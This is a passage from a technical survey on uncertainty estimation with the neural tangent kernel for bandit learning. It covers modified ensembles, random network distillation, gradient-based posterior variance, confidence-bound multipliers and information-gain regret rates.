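He and colleagues repair the ensemble by giving each member a random initial function whose covariance is the full NTK. The network's own f_0 supplies q, so a second function δ has to supply k − q. To construct it, they draw a second set of initial weights, set its last layer to zero, and call the result θ*. Then

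δ(x) = ∇f_0(x)ᵀθ*.

Given the initial weights θ_0, δ is a random linear combination of the gradients for the lower layers, so its covariance is those layers' contribution to the empirical NTK. In the infinite-width limit, this covariance is k − q and δ is independent of f_0, so the starting function f_0 + δ has covariance k. Each ensemble member trains f_θ + δ with δ held fixed. This leaves the gradients unchanged, so training still follows the NTK. The trained member is then an exact draw from the noise-free NTK-GP posterior, and the variance in the example rises from 0.65 to 1.56. Computing δ takes one extra product of the gradient with a fixed vector, which adds little computation compared with training an ordinary ensemble.

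With noisy rewards, the penalty s²‖θ − θ_0‖² changes the weights to a(x) = (K_n + s²I)⁻¹k(x). This gives the right mean, but the variance across ensemble members is too small by s²a(x)ᵀa(x). He et al. correct this by adding independent noise of variance s² to each member's training targets. The method suits Thompson sampling because each trained member is one draw of the reward function.

In a one-dimensional test with 20 points in two clusters, only the modified ensemble matched the exact NTK-GP posterior. The standard ensembles were overconfident away from the data. In predicting flight delays, modified ensembles trained on the first 700,000 flights did slightly worse than standard ones on the next flights, but better on flights from later in the year. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on a mixture of digits and images of letters, the modified ensembles had over 15%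 lower error than standard ones among predictions with confidence above 0.6, but about 0.2% more error on the digits themselves. A similar test with photographs showed no clear difference. He and colleagues do not claim that the larger variance is always better, since every such model is misspecified in practice.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. A target network r keeps its random initial weights, and a second network h learns to match r's outputs on the data. The squared difference between their outputs is small where there is data and larger elsewhere, so it serves as a measure of novelty. The method has worked well for exploration in reinforcement learning, but it was unclear what its error measures.

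Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, answer this for infinitely wide networks. The difference h − r follows the same linear training equation as any other network error. After training it equals the initial difference at x minus a(x)ᵀ times the initial differences at the training inputs. The networks h and r start as independent draws with covariance q, so their initial difference has covariance 2q. The expected squared error is therefore twice the variance of a standard deep ensemble. In the example it is 1.30, and half of it is the ensemble's 0.65. (One of the paper's equations leaves out the factor of one half, but its proof and a later theorem include it.)

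Practical versions give both networks H outputs and average the squared errors. At infinite width the outputs are independent even though they share hidden layers, and half this average has the same distribution as the sample variance of H + 1 separately trained networks. Both estimates have a relative standard deviation of √(2/H), which is about 70% for four outputs or five networks, and about 6% for 512 outputs.

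Zanger and colleagues then change the target so that the method measures posterior variance. They replace r with He and colleagues' function δ, built from the gradients of h at its initial weights. The initial difference then has covariance q + (k − q) = k, and the trained difference has exactly the covariance of the noise-free NTK-GP posterior, with no factor of one half. Each output's error is a draw from the posterior, shifted to have mean zero. Adding this error to a separate estimate of the posterior mean gives a Thompson sample, so a learner needs two trained networks instead of one network per draw.

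Zanger and colleagues tested both versions on 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions, with 512 separate networks as the reference. The average discrepancy fell sharply as the networks got wider. Their theory covers only infinitely wide networks, and they leave open how the method relates to ensembles when finite networks learn features.

### Estimating the posterior variance by gradient descent

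Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, compute the posterior variance directly, without random draws from a posterior. They write K_n in terms of its eigenvalues λ_i and unit eigenvectors e_i. With a(x) = (K_n + s²I)⁻¹k(x), the posterior variance becomes

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σ_i λ_i (a(x)ᵀe_i)² − s²a(x)ᵀa(x).

If the rewards were the entries of e_i, the posterior mean at x would be a(x)ᵀe_i. A network trained on these artificial rewards, with the usual penalty and with its initial output subtracted, therefore computes a(x)ᵀe_i. Training one such network for each of the largest eigenvalues gives most of the sum.

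The formula subtracts an amount for each eigenvector, so stopping after a few overestimates the posterior variance. The simplest version also omits the last term, which is at most s² at a training input and at most a quarter of k(x, x) at any input. In the 60-degree example with noise variance 0.1, this version gives 1.60, while the posterior variance is 1.58. An overestimate is acceptable for a learner that needs an upper bound, though the learner will explore somewhat more than necessary. Training more networks on pure noise can provide an estimate of the last term.

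The only experiment is a one-dimensional regression, in which five such networks produced error bars that looked similar to the exact ones. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek computed the eigenvectors from the full matrix of gradients, which would be infeasible for a large network, and they suggest methods that need less computation but do not test them. A bandit learner would also need to retrain the networks as the data grow, because each new input changes the eigenvectors.

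### The gradient form and its cost

A learner can also skip the extra networks and put the gradients into the formula for the variance. Many papers on bandits scale the weights so that the gradient, g(x), is √m times the ∇f_0(x) of the previous section. The empirical kernel is then g(x)ᵀg(x′)/m. Let G be the matrix with one row g(x_i)ᵀ/√m per observation, and let φ = g(x)/√m. The posterior variance is

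φᵀ[I − Gᵀ(GGᵀ + s²I)⁻¹G]φ.

Since (GᵀG + s²I)Gᵀ = Gᵀ(GGᵀ + s²I), multiplying the bracket by GᵀG + s²I gives s²I. The bracket is therefore s²(GᵀG + s²I)⁻¹, and

σ²(x) = s² g(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ g(x)/m, where Z = s²I + Σ_i g(x_i)g(x_i)ᵀ/m.

With no data, Z is s²I and the formula gives the prior variance k̂(x, x). Some algorithms drop the leading s², which divides every standard deviation by s, so their exploration multipliers are on a different scale.

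This is the exact posterior variance of the linearised network at any width, with a standard normal prior on the weight changes, although the actual network may be far from linear. *AdaptNTK* (2026) uses this to select training data for neural network models of atoms. It takes the gradients at the trained weights of a finite network, so the linearisation holds near those weights, not near the random initialisation.

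The matrix Z has one row and one column per weight. A network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has 2,100 weights, so Z has 4.4 million entries, which is easy to store. With a million weights, Z has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The theory applies to wide networks, which makes the problem worse. In a network with two or more hidden layers of width m, the number of weights grows like m², so the number of entries in Z grows like m⁴.

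The kernel form needs only an n-by-n matrix for n observations. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of operations as n³ + n²p for a network with p weights. With 10,000 observations and a million weights, n²p is 10¹⁴. If the gradients are always taken at the initial weights, a learner can add one row to the matrix per round, but it must store or recompute 10,000 gradients of a million numbers each. If they are taken at the latest trained weights, retraining changes the whole matrix.

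### What the cheaper versions leave out

The diagonal approximation keeps only the p diagonal entries of Z, so it ignores the correlations the data create between weights. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, k(x, x) = 2, s² = 0.1, and all the entries of φ have the same absolute value. One observation at x should reduce the variance there from 2 to 0.095. The diagonal version reduces it only to 1.996 and needs 500 observations to halve it. Those observations give no information about a second input whose features are the same size but orthogonal to the first one's, so the variance there should stay at 2, but the diagonal version halves it too. The approximation can therefore overestimate or underestimate the variance. Real gradients have unequal entries and fall somewhere between this extreme case and the exact formula.

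Kronecker factoring keeps more, replacing the large matrix with the Kronecker product of two smaller ones (*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, 2025). In the usual layer-by-layer version, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with 10¹². This version discards the links between layers and any dependence within a layer that doesn't fit the product form.

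Last-layer methods use only the gradient with respect to the output weights, which is the vector of hidden-unit outputs. For a width of 1,000, Z is 1,000 by 1,000. These methods omit the uncertainty from all earlier layers, and in the infinite-width limit they give the NNGP posterior variance, which is 0.63 in the example where the NTK-GP variance is 1.56. Last-layer error bars often look adequate, perhaps because they are close to those of a standard ensemble at every angle in the table above.

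Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues recover part of the variance lost by using only the last layer. They fit the earlier-layer gradients as a linear function of the last-layer features by least squares, which changes the kernel but keeps the matrix at last-layer size. They prove that the resulting variance is never below the plain last-layer variance, but it still omits the part of the gradients that is not linear in the last-layer features. In a simulated bandit where the best action gives a high reward only in a small region of contexts, Thompson sampling with this variance had a regret of 21.8 at the hardest setting, measured relative to random choice, compared with 55.8 for the plain last-layer variance. They also report a regret of 24.4, taken from an earlier paper, for a variational method that treats only the last layer as uncertain, so the result doesn't show that the earlier layers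 are essential.

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights instead of the random ones. Its covariance is the inverse of the loss function's second-derivative matrix. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) traces the method's use for neural networks to work by David MacKay in the early 1990s. The linearised version drops the network's own second derivatives. For squared error with the right penalty, this gives the formula with Z above, using gradients at the trained weights. The result describes the uncertainty around a single solution and leaves out different solutions that fit the data equally well. The full matrix is as large as before, so most practical versions cover only the last layer's weights, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

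With click rewards, networks usually train on cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, and the linearised Laplace variance then depends on the rewards. Each observation enters Z with weight P(1 − P), where P is the predicted click probability, so one at P = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at P = 0.01. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove that penalising distance from the initial weights keeps such networks in the kernel regime, whereas training on 0-or-1 labels without this penalty makes the outputs diverge. They also find that the Laplace variance is at least as large as a Gaussian approximation to the variance across random starts, even when the initial functions have the full NTK as their covariance, as in He and colleagues' repair. For squared error, the difference is s²a(x)ᵀa(x), which He and colleagues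 restore by adding noise to the training targets.

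## When does the posterior variance bound the prediction error?

The UCB rule controls regret as long as the inequality

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x)

holds for every option in every round. No finite β_t makes it hold for every function f. Two reward functions that agree at every input so far but differ enormously at x get the same interval at x, and at least one of them falls outside it. The inequality is a theorem only under conditions on f, on the noise and on how the learner picks its inputs, and these conditions determine how large β_t has to be.

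### Data without noise

Suppose f has kernel norm at most B and the learner observes f(x_1) to f(x_n) exactly. With a(x) = K_n⁻¹k(x) as before, the prediction is μ(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) f(x_i). By the reproducing property, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, so

f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σ_i a_i(x) k(·, x_i)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. The norm of f is at most B. The squared norm of the other function is k(x, x) − 2a(x)ᵀk(x) + a(x)ᵀK_n a(x), which is the posterior variance without noise, so

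|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B σ(x).

This argument does not use probability, so the multiplier β_t = B works for all inputs and any amount of data, even if the learner uses past rewards to choose its inputs. A smaller constant would fail for some f. Multiplying the function on the right of the inner product by B/σ(x) gives one such f, which has norm B, equals zero at every input in the data, and equals Bσ(x) at x.

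The interval shrinks further if the learner also uses the rewards. The posterior mean is the function of smallest norm that fits the data, and its squared norm is yᵀK_n⁻¹y. The difference f − μ is orthogonal to it, so the error is at most √(B² − yᵀK_n⁻¹y) σ(x). In the running example, with a ReLU kernel and a reward of 1 at an input x′ 60 degrees from x, yᵀK_n⁻¹y is 0.5. If B = 1, f(x) lies within 0.88 of the prediction 0.47, whereas the simpler bound only places it within 1.25.

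### Noisy data from inputs fixed in advance

Now let y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale ν. This means that the average of exp(ηε_i) is at most exp(η²ν²/2) for every number η, so the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation ν. Click rewards satisfy this with ν = 0.5. The weights are now a(x) = (K_n + s²I)⁻¹k(x), and the error has two parts:

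f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σ_i a_i(x) f(x_i)] − a(x)ᵀε.

The bracketed term is the smoothing error, and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds it by B√(σ²(x) − s²a(x)ᵀa(x)), which is at most Bσ(x). The expression under the root cannot be negative, so the norm of a(x) is at most σ(x)/s.

If the inputs have nothing to do with the noise, a(x) is a fixed vector. The noise term a(x)ᵀε is then sub-Gaussian with scale at most νσ(x)/s, and with probability at least 1 − δ

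|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ [B + (ν/s)√(2 log(2/δ))] σ(x).

*Open Problem* (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi, 2021) gives this bound for a single input x. It also states that the bound extends to all inputs at once for functions satisfying a Lipschitz or similar condition, if the logarithmic term grows to order d log n + log(1/δ).

Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, prove a similar interval for trained networks with smooth activations. The interval has extra terms that shrink as the network gets wider and trains longer. Their theorem also assumes the inputs are independent of the noise.

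### A reward function drawn from the Gaussian process

Suppose instead that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process with kernel k, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance s². Given the data, f(x) is then exactly normal with mean μ_t(x) and standard deviation σ_t(x), so f(x) falls more than β standard deviations from the mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2).

To cover K options in every round, the learner divides its allowed failure probability δ among them. Round t gets the share 6δ/(π²t²), and these shares add up to δ. The resulting multiplier, which Kassraie and Krause use for the NTK, is

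β_t = √(2 log(Kt²π²/(6δ))).

The multiplier on the posterior standard deviation grows like the square root of log t, where t is the round number. For 10 options and δ = 0.05, it is 5.5 in round 100 and 7.0 in round 10,000.

In this setting the learner can base its choices on past rewards without needing a wider interval. The posterior already accounts for all the data, and the choice of x_t uses nothing else, so it gives no further information about f. However, the failure probability is an average over random draws of f, so for a particular f it may be much higher than δ.

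### Inputs that depend on past rewards

A bandit algorithm chooses its inputs using past rewards, and most regret guarantees assume a fixed f. This combination requires the widest confidence bounds. The bound on the smoothing error still holds, but the noise term is harder to control because the weights a(x) depend on all the inputs, and later inputs depend on earlier noise. As a result, a(x) may align with ε.

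The greedy learner that gave up on the better of two articles after one failed trial shows how this happens. A learner that drops an option after bad luck collects no more data on it to offset that luck, whereas a learner with a fixed schedule would have kept sampling the option and averaged the bad luck out.

The standard proof allows for the worst possible alignment. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the noise term gives

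|a(x)ᵀε| ≤ (σ(x)/s) √(εᵀK_n(K_n + s²I)⁻¹ε).

The square root no longer depends on x. It measures the length of the noise vector after weighting its component along each eigenvector of K_n by λ/(λ + s²), where λ is the eigenvalue. The weight is close to 1 if λ is far above s² and close to 0 if λ is far below it. If N eigenvalues are far above s², the length is about ν√N. The noise along a single direction fixed in advance is only about ν, but with adaptive inputs the proof has to cover all N directions.

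Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a short proof that bounds this length for any rule of choosing inputs. Let Q_t be the squared length after t observations and D_t the determinant of I + K_t/s², and define

M_t = D_t^(−1/2) exp(Q_t/(2ν²)).

Given the past, the expected value of M_{t+1} is at most M_t, so M_t behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets favourable odds. Ville's inequality states that such wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If it stays below 1/δ, then Q_t is less than ν²[log D_t + 2 log(1/δ)] in every round. The maximum information gain γ_t is the largest value that ½ log D_t can take for any t inputs, which gives

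β_t = B + (ν/s)√(2γ_t + 2 log(1/δ)).

This holds for all rounds and inputs at once. Whitehouse and colleagues trace the inequality to Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis, which kernel bandit researchers had largely overlooked. Srinivas and colleagues had proved an earlier version with extra logarithmic factors, and Chowdhury and Gopalan removed these in 2017.

The table compares the three multipliers for 10 options, 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.05, B = 1 and ν = s. In the row for inputs chosen without looking at rewards, δ is divided equally among the 100,000 intervals.

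| Reward function | Choice of inputs | β_t | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the Gaussian process | Any rule that uses past data | √(2 log(Kt²π²/(6δ))) | 7.0 |
| Fixed, norm at most B | Without looking at rewards | B + (ν/s)√(2 log(2KT/δ)) | 6.5 |
| Fixed, norm at most B | Any rule that uses past data | B + (ν/s)√(2γ_t + 2 log(1/δ)) | 15 if γ_t = 100, 90 if γ_t = 4,000 |

A value of 4,000 is realistic for the NTK. Kassraie and Krause's bound on γ_T for ReLU networks grows roughly like T^((d−1)/d), which is about 4,000 for d = 10 and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A multiplier of 90 makes the interval almost useless at first. If B = 1 and k(x, x) = 2, the learner knows before seeing any data that every reward lies between −1.41 and 1.41. The interval is narrower than this range only where the posterior standard deviation has fallen from 1.41 to below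 0.016.

A learner can reduce the multiplier by replacing the worst-case 2γ_t with the log-determinant computed from its own data, as Zhou and colleagues' NeuralUCB does. It can also make some of its data independent of the noise on purpose. In Kassraie and Krause's "Sup" variant, the learner alternates between random exploration and UCB steps, and calculates its confidence bounds only from the exploration rounds. The logarithmic multiplier then applies, but each interval uses only part of the data.

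### Is the wider interval necessary?

Vakili and colleagues posed this as an open problem in 2021. They expected a better proof to replace the √γ_t in the multiplier with a term of order √(d log t). The answer matters because the standard regret bound for UCB with a kernel model (GP-UCB) is of order β_T√(Tγ_T). With the adaptive multiplier, this becomes γ_T√T, which is no better than linear in T if γ_T grows as fast as √T. Several more complicated algorithms achieve regret of order √(Tγ_T) by using independent data or batches.

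Whitehouse and colleagues partly solved the problem by proving sublinear regret for GP-UCB without narrowing the interval. They treat s² as an adjustable penalty instead of fixing it at the noise variance. A larger s² reduces both ν/s and γ_T, but increases σ_t because the model gives the data less weight. For example, if the kernel's eigenvalues fall like 1/i², γ_T grows like √T for fixed s², and the old regret bound is linear up to logarithms. Letting s² grow like T^(1/3) lowers the bound to order T^(5/6), while the Sup-type algorithms achieve T^(3/4).

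In the same year, Lattimore's *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* proved that the wide interval is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem. Each input consists of a number *a* and a second part *b* that follows a schedule fixed in advance. The reward function is either zero everywhere or the sum of *a* and an unknown function of *b*, each with probability one half. The rule for choosing inputs sets *a* to the negative of the current estimate of the unknown function at *b*. The predicted reward is then zero under both hypotheses, so the observations never change the odds between them. But the posterior variance shrinks as *a* varies, as if this variation were evidence about the coefficient of *a*, and σ becomes too small for the real error. Lattimore also simulated a simple discrete-time version 1,000 times, with 100,000 observations each.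 The true coefficient was 0, but the regression estimates clustered around 1.

*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, November 2026) proves the result in discrete time, the setting of the original question. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic kernel in b, on a fixed two-dimensional domain, and the reward function is −Ba. The learner goes through the same grid of b values 20 times and sets each a by a formula based on the past noise. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a point fixed before any data is at least a constant times (B + (ν/s)√γ_n)σ(x), where n is the number of observations. This lower bound matches the standard upper bound up to constants. For one choice of the periodic kernel's smoothness, γ_n grows like √n, so β_n grows like n^(1/4).

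No proof that works for every kernel and every way of choosing inputs can therefore give a polylogarithmic multiplier. But Hu and Simchi-Levi's rule for choosing inputs uses the true reward function to recover the noise exactly, which a real learner can't do, and they note that a proof tailored to the inputs GP-UCB chooses might do better. They also leave open the case of the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels on their own. Their theorem doesn't settle the NTK's case either, because the NTK is not a sum of the kind they use.

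There is some evidence that GP-UCB itself is part of the problem. *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) proves that, for Matérn kernels, GP-UCB cannot reach the best possible regret rate if the product of the exploration multiplier and the regularisation parameter grows like a power of T, as it does in most existing analyses. The theorem assumes that the confidence intervals hold uniformly.

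### What a norm bound requires under the NTK

Apart from the Gaussian process setting, every result above assumes ‖f‖ ≤ B. For the NTK on the unit sphere, we can translate this into a condition on how smooth f is. Spherical harmonics are the sphere's counterpart of sine waves, and their degree ℓ plays the role of frequency. Let E_ℓ be the sum of the squared coefficients of f at degree ℓ, and μ_ℓ the NTK's eigenvalue there. Then

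‖f‖² = Σ_ℓ E_ℓ/μ_ℓ.

Bietti and Bach proved that μ_ℓ falls like ℓ^(−d) for ReLU networks, so the norm is finite only if the sum of ℓ^d E_ℓ is finite. A function has r square-integrable derivatives when the sum of ℓ^(2r) E_ℓ is finite, so the reward function needs about d/2 of them, or 10 for inputs with 20 features. Kassraie and Krause describe the assumption as less restrictive than usual for kernel bandits, because the eigenvalues of smoother kernels fall faster. This is true when comparing kernels at the same d, but the number of derivatives required still grows with the number of features.

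A single hidden unit, max(0, wᵀx), can fail this condition. Because it has a kink where wᵀx = 0, its E_ℓ falls like ℓ^(−4) at even degrees, as the squared Fourier coefficients of a triangle wave do. The norm is a sum of terms like ℓ^(d−4), which is finite for d = 2 but infinite for d ≥ 3. Equivalently, the unit has fewer than 3/2 square-integrable derivatives, but the NTK's function space requires d/2. So with three or more features, a one-unit network can represent reward functions that no finite B covers.

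A function outside the space may still be close to one inside it. Suppose f differs by at most e, at every input, from a function of norm B. The differences at the n data points form a vector of length at most e√n, and a(x) has length at most σ(x)/s, so the interval still holds if we add e√n/s to the multiplier and e to the half-width. With e = 0.01, s = 0.5 and 10,000 observations, the term added to the multiplier is 2. This term keeps growing with the number of observations unless the learner switches to a closer approximation with a larger B.

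### Random draws have infinite norm

Neither the norm-bounded setting nor the Gaussian process setting is a special case of the other. A draw from the process has independent random coefficients, each with variance equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. Its squared RKHS norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by its eigenvalue. Each term has expected value 1 and there are infinitely many terms, so the expected squared norm is infinite. Kassraie and Krause give this argument. Kanagawa and colleagues cite a stronger result, Driscoll's theorem, which implies that a draw lies outside the RKHS with probability one whenever the RKHS is infinite-dimensional.

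For the NTK, a typical draw is much rougher than functions in the RKHS. The number of harmonics of degree ℓ grows like ℓ^(d−2), so E_ℓ for a typical draw falls like ℓ^(−2). In any dimension, such a draw has square-integrable derivatives only of order below 1/2, about the roughness of a Brownian path, whereas membership in the RKHS requires them up to order d/2. Draws belong to a larger function space, which Kanagawa and colleagues describe as a power of the RKHS.

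The set of functions with finite RKHS norm has probability zero under the Gaussian process, so a guarantee that holds for 95% of draws could fail for every function in that set. A theorem about functions with norm at most B also does not apply to a typical draw. A learner who wants to use the smaller Bayesian multiplier must believe that the reward function is as rough as a draw from the NTK-GP. The single hidden unit, with d ≥ 3, is smoother than a typical draw but too rough for the RKHS, so neither guarantee covers it.

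### A norm for finitely many contexts

Zhou and colleagues write of NeuralUCB that "No assumption is made about the reward function other than boundedness". They can avoid the smoothness condition because the learner sees only finitely many contexts, K in each of T rounds. Let h be the vector of the TK expected rewards and H the NTK matrix on these contexts. As in the noise-free case, √(hᵀH⁻¹h) is the smallest norm of any function that has these rewards at these contexts. It is finite for any h because Zhou and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of H is λ_0 > 0, which makes H invertible.

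The regret theorem then requires a parameter S of at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), which replaces B in the multiplier. The factor 2 allows for the difference between a finite network's empirical kernel and the limiting kernel. The quantity √(hᵀH⁻¹h) is at most B for any number of contexts if f has kernel norm at most B, but it can grow without limit as the contexts fill the sphere if f lies outside the RKHS.

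The minimum RKHS norm of a reward function depends on how much the rewards differ between nearby contexts. Under the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, a function with rewards of 1 and 0 at two contexts 60 degrees apart has a norm of at least 0.80. If the contexts are one degree apart, the norm is at least 9.2. For click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 at contexts also one degree apart, the minimum is only 1.0.

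For rewards between 0 and 1, hᵀH⁻¹h is at most TK/λ_0. Reward functions drawn from the Gaussian process come close to this growth, because the expected value of hᵀH⁻¹h is then the trace of HH⁻¹, which equals the number of points, TK. *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) uses this trace identity. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the expected value is 100,000, so S would have to be about 450.

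For a well-chosen S, NeuralUCB's regret bound is of order √(d̃T) √(max{d̃, hᵀH⁻¹h}) up to logarithms, where d̃ is the effective dimension. If hᵀH⁻¹h grows in proportion to T, the bound grows at least as fast as T and does not guarantee sublinear regret. The theorem therefore needs only bounded rewards, as claimed, but its bound is sublinear only if the rewards are also smooth relative to the NTK.

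### Guessing B too low

B is unknown, and the learner can't compute √(hᵀH⁻¹h) either, because this depends on the true rewards at contexts it hasn't seen yet. It therefore has to use a guess. A guess that is too high makes the intervals too wide, and the learner explores more than it needs to, while one that is too low can make it keep choosing a bad option.

In the noise-free example with two options x′ and x at 60 degrees, suppose the true rewards are 1 at x′ and 1.5 at x. A function with these values needs a norm of at least 1.09. A learner that assumes a norm bound of B = 0.75 and has observed the reward at x′ concludes that f(x) lies between 0.16 and 0.78. It therefore chooses x′ in every round and gets 0.5 less reward each time than x would give. Its data never contradict the assumed bound, because a function of norm 0.71 also gives a reward of 1 at x′.

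The data can show that a guess for B is too small, but never that it is large enough. Without noise, any guess below √(yᵀK_n⁻¹y) is too small. In the example, this rules out guesses below 0.71, but the learner would need a guess above 0.82 to try x. Hu and Simchi-Levi's lower bound also contains B, so for their kernel an interval of this form can be valid for all functions of norm B only if its width grows in proportion to B.

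In experiments, researchers usually tune the multiplier instead of deriving it from B. On a digit-classification task, for example, Kassraie and Krause chose theirs by a light search over powers of ten, from 1 downwards. These values are all smaller than any multiplier in the table above, so the confidence theorems don't cover the intervals the algorithm used.

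## How large is the maximum information gain of the NTK, and what does it do to regret?

The maximum information gain γ_T enters the regret bound of a kernel UCB rule twice. It appears in the exploration multiplier when the learner's inputs depend on past rewards, and it bounds the total posterior uncertainty at the inputs the learner chooses over T rounds. For very smooth kernels, γ_T grows slowly enough to have little effect on the regret bound. For the ReLU NTK, it grows almost as fast as T when the inputs have many features, which makes the ordinary UCB guarantee useless.

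### From posterior variance to regret

For T inputs with kernel matrix K_T,

γ_T = max over x_1, …, x_T of ½ log det(I + K_T/s²).

The expression after the maximum is the mutual information between T noisy rewards and a function drawn from the Gaussian process, which measures how much the rewards reduce uncertainty about the function. It is in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, where k(x, x) = 2, and s² = 0.1, one observation yields ½ log 21 = 1.52 nats. A second observation adds only 0.33 nats at the same input, but another 1.52 at the opposite point of the sphere, because the kernel value between the two points is 0.

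We can build up the determinant one round at a time. Given the earlier data, the reward in round t has variance σ_t²(x_t) + s², of which s² is noise, so

½ log det(I + K_T/s²) = ½ Σ_t log(1 + σ_t²(x_t)/s²).

As the first section showed, the UCB rule loses at most 2β_t σ_t(x_t) in round t as long as its confidence bounds hold. If β_t never decreases, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R_T ≤ 2β_T Σ_t σ_t(x_t) ≤ 2β_T √(T Σ_t σ_t²(x_t)).

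Let κ be the largest prior variance k(x, x). The posterior variance v always lies between 0 and κ, and because the logarithm is concave, v ≤ κ log(1 + v/s²)/log(1 + κ/s²) on that range. Summing over rounds bounds the total variance by 2κγ_T/log(1 + κ/s²), and therefore

R_T ≤ β_T √(C T γ_T), where C = 8κ/log(1 + κ/s²).

In the example C is about 5.3. The argument goes back to Srinivas and colleagues, and Kassraie and Krause use it for the NTK.

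The bound is informative only if γ_T grows more slowly than T. If all inputs were uncorrelated under the kernel, each round would yield the full 1.52 nats and γ_T would be 1.52T. If the learner instead sees the same K options in every round, the kernel matrix has rank at most K, so the information gain is at most (K/2) log(1 + κT/(Ks²)). For ten options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 50 nats under any kernel with κ = 2. The news problem is the difficult case because its contexts keep changing.

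### Eigenvalues set the growth rate

Let μ_ℓ be the kernel's eigenvalue for spherical harmonics of degree ℓ, as in the previous section, and let N_ℓ be the number of harmonics of that degree. Because the sphere is rotationally symmetric, degree ℓ contributes the same amount, μ_ℓ N_ℓ, to the prior variance k(x, x) at every x.

To bound γ_T, Kassraie and Krause split the spectrum at some degree ℓ_0. The harmonics up to ℓ_0, called the head, form a linear model with D features, so their information gain is at most (D/2) log(1 + κT/(Ds²)), for the same reason as with D fixed options. The tail is the infinitely many remaining harmonics, which have small eigenvalues. Since log det(I + M) is at most the trace of M, the tail adds at most (T/2s²) Σ μ_ℓ N_ℓ, summed over ℓ > ℓ_0. Raising ℓ_0 increases the head's bound and decreases the tail's, so the best choice of ℓ_0 balances the two.

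For the ReLU NTK, μ_ℓ falls like ℓ^(−d) while N_ℓ grows like ℓ^(d−2). Their product falls like ℓ^(−2), so the tail sum is of order 1/ℓ_0, and D is of order ℓ_0^(d−1). The head and the tail balance when ℓ_0^d is about T/log T, which gives

γ_T = O(T^((d−1)/d) (log T)^(1/d)).

The slow decay matters because there are so many harmonics. With d = 20, there are 10,395 harmonics of degree at most 4, so after 10,000 rounds the learner has fewer observations than coefficients to estimate, even if the reward function has no components of higher degree.

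The squared-exponential kernel has eigenvalues that fall faster than exponentially in ℓ. A cut-off of order log T/log log T makes the tail negligible and leaves only a power of log T features in the head. Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, proves a bound that becomes γ_T = O((log T)^d/(log log T)^(d−1)) on the sphere in d dimensions. Ignoring constants, this expression is about 380 for d = 3 and a million rounds, compared with 24,000 for the NTK.

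The NTK behaves like the more familiar Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets the smoothness of its functions. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, on the sphere, the ReLU NTK of a network with two or more hidden layers has the same function space as the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the roughest in common use. With one hidden layer and no biases, the NTK's space is a proper subset because it lacks nonlinear odd functions.

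The NTK's eigenvalues also decay polynomially on domains other than the sphere. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) derives the rate i^(−(d+1)/d) for the i-th eigenvalue on general domains such as the cube [−1, 1]^d. The rate on the sphere has the same form, with the surface dimension d − 1 in place of d. Eigenvalue decay alone does not bound γ_T, because the tail of the kernel's eigenfunction expansion must be small at every input, not just on average. Symmetry guarantees this on the sphere, but on other domains a proof needs some control over the eigenfunctions. The usual assumption is that they are uniformly bounded, and Iwazaki notes that it is unclear whether this holds in general.

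### Sublinear in name

With the multipliers from the previous section, the regret bound is √(Tγ_T) up to logarithms if f is a draw from the NTK-GP, and γ_T√T if f is fixed and the inputs depend on past rewards. The table lists the resulting exponents of T, ignoring logarithms, and the factor by which T must grow to halve the bound on average regret implied by √(Tγ_T).

| Features d | γ_T | Adaptive bound γ_T√T | Bound √(Tγ_T) | More rounds needed to halve the average |
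|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 16 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 64 times |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 1 million times |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.975 | 1.1 trillion times |

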